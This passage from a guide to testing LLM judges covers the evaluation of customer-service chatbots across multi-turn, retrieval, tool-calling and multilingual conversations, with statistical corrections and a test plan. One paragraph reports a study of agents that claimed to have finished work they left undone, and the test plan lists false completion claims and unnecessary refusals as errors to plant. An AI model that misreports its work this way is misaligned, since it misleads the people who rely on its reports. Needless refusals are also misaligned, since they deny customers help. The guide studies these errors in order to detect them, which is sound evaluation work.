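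OpenAI's o3 came closest to people's overall scores. On lack of empathy and lack of common sense, even the best judges had an F1 score below 0.4. These results may overstate the judges' accuracy, because Mendonça and colleagues chose the conversations using GPT-4.1's labels, so faults that GPT-4.1 misses are probably underrepresented. This selection may also explain why GPT-4.1 found the largest share of the faults when tested as a judge.

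### Tools across several requests

In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, November 2026), an agent uses tools to handle three related requests in one English conversation. GPT-OSS 120B judged whether each request succeeded, and its agreement with people was substantial (kappa 0.68). For a five-part rubric on conversation quality, weighted kappa was 0.53.

When the judge assesses the third request, however, it receives only the tool results from that request. If the agent looked up a match schedule for the first request and reuses it for the third, the judge has no source to check the schedule against. All nine agents scored 2 to 16 points lower on the third request than on the first. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of this drop comes from the missing evidence.

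Comparing the judge with people may not reveal that the judge's prompt is missing evidence. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 tool-calling runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, using the same information the judge received, including the changes to the database. This is a fair test of whether the judge interprets the evidence as experts do. But if the prompt leaves out an earlier tool result, the experts don't see it either, so someone with the full record should also label some of the runs.

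*ToolTurns* also shows why a team shouldn't average scores that measure different things. GPT-5.4 mini had the best weighted quality score of the nine agents but the second-lowest success rate, at 56.3%. On one problem, it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality while failing all three requests.

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full combination, with Japanese customer-service conversations that involve a written policy and tools. It mainly tests agents, but it also uses GPT-5.6 Sol to sort failed runs by cause. In a machine-translated version of the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 54 of GLM-5.2's 86 failures to the test environment rather than to the agent or the simulated customer. In the carefully localized version, it attributed only 4 of 63 to the environment.

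The main cause was that the tool descriptions were in Japanese while the tools still expected English values. Names also caused trouble because customers gave them in Japanese script and the database stored them in English. A judge given only the failed lookup could easily attribute the failure to the agent. A lookup could fail in the same way when a customer writes their name in Hindi script, so the shop should look up orders by number.

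### Damaged answers in four languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, June 2026) damages a good answer, for example by cutting off the end or changing a number, and tests whether the judge prefers the original. This method needs no human labels. The paper also defines nine ways to damage a tool trajectory, such as swapping a tool or inventing a call, but reports no judge results for them.

The results by language support few conclusions. The only judge was a 4-bit quantized version of Qwen 2.5 7B, and each language had ten source answers. The judge preferred the original over the damaged version in 83.5% of its verdicts in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. Each source answer accounts for 20 of the 200 verdicts in its language, so two unusual Swahili answers could explain the whole gap. One type of damage removes capitalized words, but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital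 letters.

KC reports combined reliability scores of 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. KC describes the gap as 23 points, but it is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score. The result is a reason to test a judge in Swahili before using it in that language, but it doesn't show how much worse other judges would do.

No published study appears to have compared an LLM judge with human raters on conversations that combine many turns, retrieved documents, tools and a language other than English.

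### A correct reply that the combined rules would fail

Suppose the kettle customer writes in Hindi, and an employee refunded the 60 euros by bank transfer the day before. The assistant finds the transfer in the payment records and replies, in Hindi, that the shop sent the money yesterday. The reply is correct, but a judge prompt that simply joins the rules for each type of conversation could fail it for three reasons.

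| Rule | Why the correct reply breaks it | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant must complete every step of the refund procedure | It rightly didn't send a second refund | A step isn't missing if the records show its purpose was already met |
| The reply must agree with the policy | The English policy says that refunds go to the original card | The records decide what happened, and the policy decides what the shop allows |
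| The reply must mention the limit of ten working days | The shop has already sent the money | Skip facts that no longer matter to the customer |

The state check has the opposite problem. It finds a 60-euro refund in the records, so it would pass an assistant that did nothing. It should also report who issued the refund and when.

The language adds another difficulty, because the Hindi word *kal* can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", depending on the verb. *Paise kal bheje gae* means "the money was sent yesterday", and *paise kal bheje jaenge* means "the money will be sent tomorrow". A judge that misreads the verb will check the wrong claim against the payment records.

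This combined prompt includes the better rules:

```
TASK: Judge the assistant's last reply and the steps behind it.
Answer each question separately. Give no overall verdict.
MATERIAL, from every turn so far:
- The conversation, with numbered messages: {conversation}
- Retrieved passages, with dates: {passages}
- Tool definitions, calls and complete results: {steps}
- The procedure: {procedure}
- Program checks, with who did what and when: {checks}
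WHICH SOURCE DECIDES:
- What has happened: the checks, then the tool results.
- What the shop allows or promises: the newest passage.
- What the customer wants: their latest message about it.
The assistant's own words are not evidence. The sources may be in
different languages. Compare meanings, not wording.
QUESTIONS:
1. CONTEXT: Does the reply respect what the customer has said?
2. POLICY: Do the passages support its claims about the rules?
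3. RECORD: Do the checks or tool results support its claims about
   what the shop has done or will do?
4. STEPS: Did the assistant follow the procedure? A step is not
   missing if the records show its purpose was already met.
5. COVERAGE: Does the reply tell the customer what they still
   need to know?
6. LANGUAGE: Is the reply in the customer's language, with no
   mistake that changes the meaning?
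OUTPUT: For each question, quote the deciding source in its
original language. Then write PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
```

A program then combines the six answers:

```
FAIL if any answer is FAIL.
REVIEW BY A PERSON if no answer is FAIL but one is UNKNOWN.
Otherwise PASS.
```

### One long prompt or several narrow judges

The team could put all six questions in one prompt or give each to a separate judge. *From Text to Voice* (2026) includes a narrow judge prompt. The judge receives the conversation, the available tools and the agent's response, and returns only 1 or 0, depending on whether the agent picked the right tool or correctly used none.

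A narrow judge has less to read, and the team can test and replace it without touching the others. But it may miss a conflict between two sources. A POLICY judge that reads only the passages would accept "The money will arrive within ten working days", although the shop sent it yesterday. The RECORD judge has the evidence against this claim but may treat it as a statement about the rules and leave it to the POLICY judge. The team can avoid such gaps by having one call list the claims in the reply and assign each to a judge. Claims about dates should go to both.

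Under either design, if each of the six answers is wrongly FAIL in 3% of good conversations, the rule could reject up to 18% of them. A team that finds this too strict can have a person review conversations that fail only on COVERAGE or LANGUAGE.

None of these studies compares the two designs on the same conversations. Mohammadi's judge, which checked both the steps and the reply in one call, checked the steps thoroughly but missed most of the invented claims. That is a reason to separate at least those two tasks. But separate calls are not enough to make a judge reliable. *ToolTurns* used one for each part of its quality rubric and still got only moderate agreement with people.

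For the shop, a sensible first version would use separate judges for POLICY and RECORD, where a missed error can cost money, and one call for the other four questions. The team should then run the single long prompt on the same conversations and keep the separate judges only if they catch more real errors.

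## How to test a judge before relying on it

The shop needs conversations with known errors to test whether separate judges catch more errors than one long prompt. More generally, a team can collect three kinds of evidence about a judge.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | How often the judge matches people on real conversations, and whether it is too strict or too lenient | Whether the people are right |
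| Detection of planted errors | Whether the judge notices a particular error that the team knows is there | How often it misses errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Consistency across repeats, orders or judges | How much of a score is noise | Whether the verdicts are right |

Planted errors are most useful for rare failures. If one conversation in a hundred contains a false promise about money, labelling 300 random conversations will turn up about three. The shop can instead add such a promise to 30 good replies. If the judge catches all 30, the shop can be 95% confident that the judge catches at least 90% of errors like these. The shop must also run the judge on the 30 original replies and subtract the false alarms, as in Mohammadi's paired discrimination.

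Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones, as they were for Mohammadi's step-checking judge, so the shop also needs people to label a random sample of real conversations.

### When people disagree about the label

In HealthBench, a test of medical answers, physicians mark whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (February 2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them, and because 94% of the cases had only two physicians, there was usually no majority to settle a split. When two physicians split, a judge can agree with only one of them, so no judge could match more than about 89% of the individual labels.

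GPT-4.1 scored a *macro-F1* of 0.709 as the judge on HealthBench. F1 combines precision and recall for one label. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. In the earlier example of 100 customer conversations, F1 is 0.94 for "pass" and 0.50 for "fail", so macro-F1 is only 0.72 even though agreement is 90%. A judge that passed every conversation would score 0.47.

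Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute its score mainly to the physicians' disagreement, which limits how high any judge can score. GPT-4.1 probably also made some mistakes of its own, because that limit is well above its score of 0.709. By the paper's published rates, a judge that got every unanimous case right and answered "not met" on every split one would score about 0.86, assuming two physicians per case and a comparison with their individual labels.

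Some disagreement comes from the case rather than the raters. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as when nothing was uncertain. This difference explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a team can reduce this kind of disagreement by giving raters the missing information. Two employees who read the kettle reply without the payment log may well disagree about whether it is true, and they could settle the question by checking the log.

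To create its own labels, the shop should have two people label each conversation separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, which could influence their labels. A third person can decide the cases where they disagree. The shop should report how often the first two agreed, because a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is doing well if the two people agree with each other 82% of the time, but badly if they agree 97% of the time.

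### Asking the same judge again

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, from June 2026, measured how often judges' verdicts change when the same comparison is repeated. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The *flip rate* of a pair is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, and it averaged 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge, 28% of the pairs had a flip rate above 20%. One pair reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

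Two runs of a judge disagree more often than its flip rate suggests. If the judge prefers answer A in 80% of runs and answer B in 20%, its flip rate is 20%, but two runs will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

The 13.6% in *The Coin Flip Judge?* comes from two small, old models judging answers selected to be close in quality. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so some of the flips may reflect position bias rather than randomness. Setting the temperature to zero, the least random setting, cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

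Taking a majority vote over several runs also helps. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90% and eleven to 95%. The 15 least stable pairs needed 15 runs to reach 90%. However, the majority of 50 runs is only the judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong.

Newer judges vary widely in how often they change their verdicts when a test is repeated. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10% across the tests. Gemini's changes mostly cancelled out, and the same models came top in every run.

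Using a second judge revealed more than rerunning the first. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every run of Gemini, but only eight held for every judge that tested them, and neither count shows which judge was right.

Running a judge several times on the same cases can also show where a rubric is unclear. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 runs in which an agent had left part of its work undone, and classified each by whether the agent admitted this, didn't mention it or claimed to have finished. Over eight repeats, it gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of the runs. In 43 of the other 69, its verdict varied between the last two categories. A team that finds such a pattern should add examples of both categories to the judge's prompt.

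### Why one overall figure is not enough

Suppose the shop tests its judge on 200 failed conversations, 180 in English and 20 in Swahili. The judge correctly fails 162 of the English ones (90%) but only 12 of the Swahili ones (60%). The overall rate is still 87%, because most of the test conversations are in English. If half the customers later write in Swahili, the overall rate will fall to 75% even though the judge hasn't changed. The Swahili rate is also very uncertain, because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 81%.

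The same problem arises with topics and error types. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o mini had an average flip rate of 39% on coding questions and below 5% on knowledge questions. A team should therefore decide which groups matter before it starts labelling, and label enough conversations in each.

### Correcting the pass rate

If a judge passes 80% of conversations, the true share of good ones may be higher or lower. The team can correct for this if it knows the judge's *sensitivity*, which is the share of good conversations it passes, and its *specificity*, which is the share of bad ones it fails. These two terms are swapped from the first section because this calculation treats "pass" as the result to detect.

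The judge passes some good conversations and, by mistake, some bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

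Suppose the shop's judge passes 80% of conversations in both English and Swahili. Its sensitivity is 0.95 in both languages, but its specificity is 0.90 in English and 0.60 in Swahili.

English: (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.85 = 82%

Swahili: (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 73%

The assistant is almost 10 points worse in Swahili, but the judge's scores are identical because it lets more bad Swahili replies through.

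Specificity, here the share of errors the judge catches, should be measured on real failures. If the judge catches 90% of planted errors in Swahili but only 60% of real ones, a team that uses the planted figure to correct its pass rate will get 82% instead of 73%.

The formula can also produce impossible results. A judge that wrongly passes 40% of bad conversations should pass at least 40% of any large sample. If it passes only 35%, the corrected rate is negative. Lee and colleagues set such results to zero, but a clearly negative result suggests that the error rates don't apply to these conversations, so the team should measure the rates again.

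### What 100 labels can settle

The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. If staff label 100 random Swahili conversations, only about 27 will be bad, and the specificity of 0.60 is estimated from those alone. Dividing by 0.55 makes any error in the estimates almost twice as large. If the judge also grades 1,000 other conversations, the corrected rate is 73%, with a 95% margin of about 12 points either way.

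The shop could get a smaller margin of error by ignoring the judge and using only the staff labels. Staff passed about 73 of the 100 conversations they labelled, which gives a margin of about 9 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both, however many conversations it grades. Even at 90%, it helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough on data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval test.

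*Prediction-powered inference* usually makes better use of the same labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions. For a pass rate, it starts from the judge's rate on the unlabelled conversations and adjusts it by the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled + (human rate − judge's rate) on labelled

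If the judge passes 80 of the 100 labelled Swahili conversations and people pass 73, the estimate is 80% − 7% = 73%.

The margin now depends mainly on how much the difference between judge and human varies from one conversation to the next. If they nearly always agree, the difference is nearly always zero, and 100 labels are enough to measure it precisely. If they often disagree, the margin can be wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

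The table shows the results for the shop, using the usual approximations for the margins.

| Estimate of the true pass rate | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 80% ± 2 | 80% ± 2 |
| Human labels only | 82% ± 7 | 73% ± 9 |
| Corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 82% ± 6 | 73% ± 12 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 82% ± 5 | 73% ± 8 |
| *PPI++* | 82% ± 5 | 73% ± 7 |

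The uncorrected rate for Swahili is 7 points too high, even though it has the narrowest margin of error. That margin accounts for chance variation in which 1,000 conversations the judge graded, but not for the judge's mistakes.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled conversations to be a random sample of those the shop wants to measure. Suppose the staff took theirs from a folder of complaints in which half the conversations had failed. The judge's pass rate on them would then be 17.5 points higher than people's, and the prediction-powered estimate would be 62.5%. The correction formula would still give 73%, because it uses the judge's error rates rather than the share of failures in the folder. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason.

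### When error rates don't carry over

The correction formula works on new data only if the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when they change, using exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Gemma was 12.7 points less accurate according to the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large.

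The correction made this worse when Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applied them to both. Gemma then appeared to be 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The method in *PPI++*, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but three times the true gap.

The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one) was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure for each model, with its interval, and not sharing error rates between models when the figures clearly differ. Sharing error rates can mislead even when the figures don't clearly differ, as in mathematics, where correcting with shared rates gave a gap of 8.9 points between models that were really 0.3 points apart.

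A shop that compares two versions of its chatbot needs labels for both. If the new version makes subtler mistakes that the judge catches less often, using the judge's error rates from the old version would make the new one look better than it is.

### Could the judge replace one of the people?

The *alternative annotator test* asks whether a judge's labels are about as good as those of another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for teams that don't have a set of known correct labels. It needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items, and it works in five steps:

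1. Set aside one person, say Amina, and keep the labels of the others.
2. For each item, check who matches the others better, Amina or the judge. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as Amina, and how often Amina does at least as well as the judge.
4. Subtract an allowance from Amina's figure, because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If the judge's figure is significantly higher than what is left, the judge wins against her.
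5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Amina and the judge tie on 75 of 100 conversations, Amina does better on 15 and the judge does better on 10. Amina's figure is 0.90 and the judge's is 0.85. With the allowance for experts, the judge must beat 0.70, which it does comfortably. With the allowance for crowdworkers, it must beat 0.80, and 0.85 is not significantly higher. The result depends on the allowance, and a judge can pass even if it is slightly worse than every person in the test.

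The basic version is also unsafe when failures are rare. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 conversations and mark 10 of them as failures. A judge that passes every conversation ties with each expert on 90 and loses on 10. It scores 0.90, significantly more than 1.00 − 0.20, so it passes the test without catching any failures. Calderon and colleagues provide a variant for unbalanced labels, which a team with few failures should use.

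On nine of the ten datasets they tried, at least one of their six models passed with some prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where the human labellers agreed with each other on only 66% of items, and a judge is less likely to pass when people disagree. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. Results also differed within a dataset. When judging summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency. For this reason, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) ran the test separately on 74 questions with true assumptions and 72 with false ones.

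### Right about the ranking, wrong about the case

A judge can rank systems correctly and still be unreliable on single conversations. Suppose chatbot A handles 80% of conversations well and chatbot B 70%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 will pass 84% of A's conversations and 78.5% of B's. It ranks A above B correctly, but both rates are too high, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.5, and the judge passes 40% of the conversations that were handled badly.

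The judge still ranks the chatbots correctly because it makes the same kinds of mistake about both. If B's bad replies are more persuasive and the judge catches only 40% of them, it will pass 84.5% of B's conversations and rank B first.

Wang, Gu and colleagues measured both abilities in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (August 2026). People labelled 931 runs in which agents had tried to complete tasks on a phone. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. They also had each judge rank 24 agents by success rate.

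The most accurate judge, Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots, ranked the agents almost exactly as people did (a Spearman correlation of 0.97). It still misjudged roughly 85 of the 931 runs. A team could use it to compare agents, but shouldn't rely on any single verdict to decide, for example, whether to refund a customer.

The ranking test was easier than it sounds because the "24 agents" are four models, each run on six sets of tasks. If some sets are harder than others, a judge can get much of the ranking right just by detecting that most runs on the hard sets fail. Choosing between two similar models on the same tasks is more difficult.

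Across the 30 judges, the more accurate ones generally ranked the agents better (a correlation of 0.89). Precision, the share of passed runs that had succeeded, had no relation to ranking quality. A judge can have high precision by passing very few runs.

The judges also erred in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods misjudged. With GPT-5 mini, there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successes that the judges had marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL 72B, there were 78, and 71 of them were failures that the judges had marked as successes.

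A team can adjust this balance by combining verdicts. When three votes from GPT-5 mini's six methods were enough to pass a run, precision was 90.0% and 93.3% of the successful runs passed. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered the share of successful runs that passed to 67.4%. The stricter rule suits a team that doesn't review conversations after they pass.

### A test plan for the four types

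A test result applies only to the judge model, the prompt and the kind of output that the team tested. When any of these changes, the team should rerun the judge on the labelled conversations, and label new ones if the chatbot has changed. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this principle in *ClinConsensus*. They trained a medical judge on physicians' labels of answers from 12 models and tested it on answers from 11 others.

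*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares an old judge with a new one using *McNemar's test*, which counts only the items that exactly one of the two judges got right. If the new judge alone is right on 15 conversations and the old judge alone is right on 5, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 could easily occur by chance.

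The sample sizes in the table are starting points. A hundred random conversations give margins of roughly 5 to 9 points, as in the shop's example. The extra conversations cover situations a random sample may miss, and the team should report them separately so they don't distort the pass rate. For each planted error, the team should use about 30 altered conversations together with their originals.

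| | Multi-turn | Retrieval-augmented | Tool-calling | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample to label | 100 random conversations, plus 30 of the longest | 100 random replies with the passages the assistant received, plus 30 questions the documents can't answer | 100 random runs with every call and result, plus 30 that failed a state check | 100 random conversations in each language |
| Who labels it | Two customer service employees who read every turn | Two people who know the policy, and a specialist to check whether it is up to date | One person who knows the procedure and one who can read the full logs | Two native speakers for each language, from the customers' region |
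| Errors to plant | A forgotten fact, a broken early instruction, a contradiction | A changed number, a dropped "up to", an invented claim, an unnecessary refusal | A wrong tool, an invented argument, a skipped check, an ignored result, a false claim of completion | A reversed "not", a wrong verb tense, a rude form of address, a reply in the wrong language |
| Measure to report | Shares of bad conversations failed and good ones passed, by length | Share of contradicted claims caught, and share of correct refusals passed | Paired discrimination for each fault, and the false-alarm rate on good runs | Pass rate with its margin, from human labels and the judge together, for each language |
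| Test again when | Conversations get longer, or the assistant's memory changes | The documents or the search system change | A tool, an error message or the procedure changes | The shop adds a language, or customers start writing in a new dialect or script |
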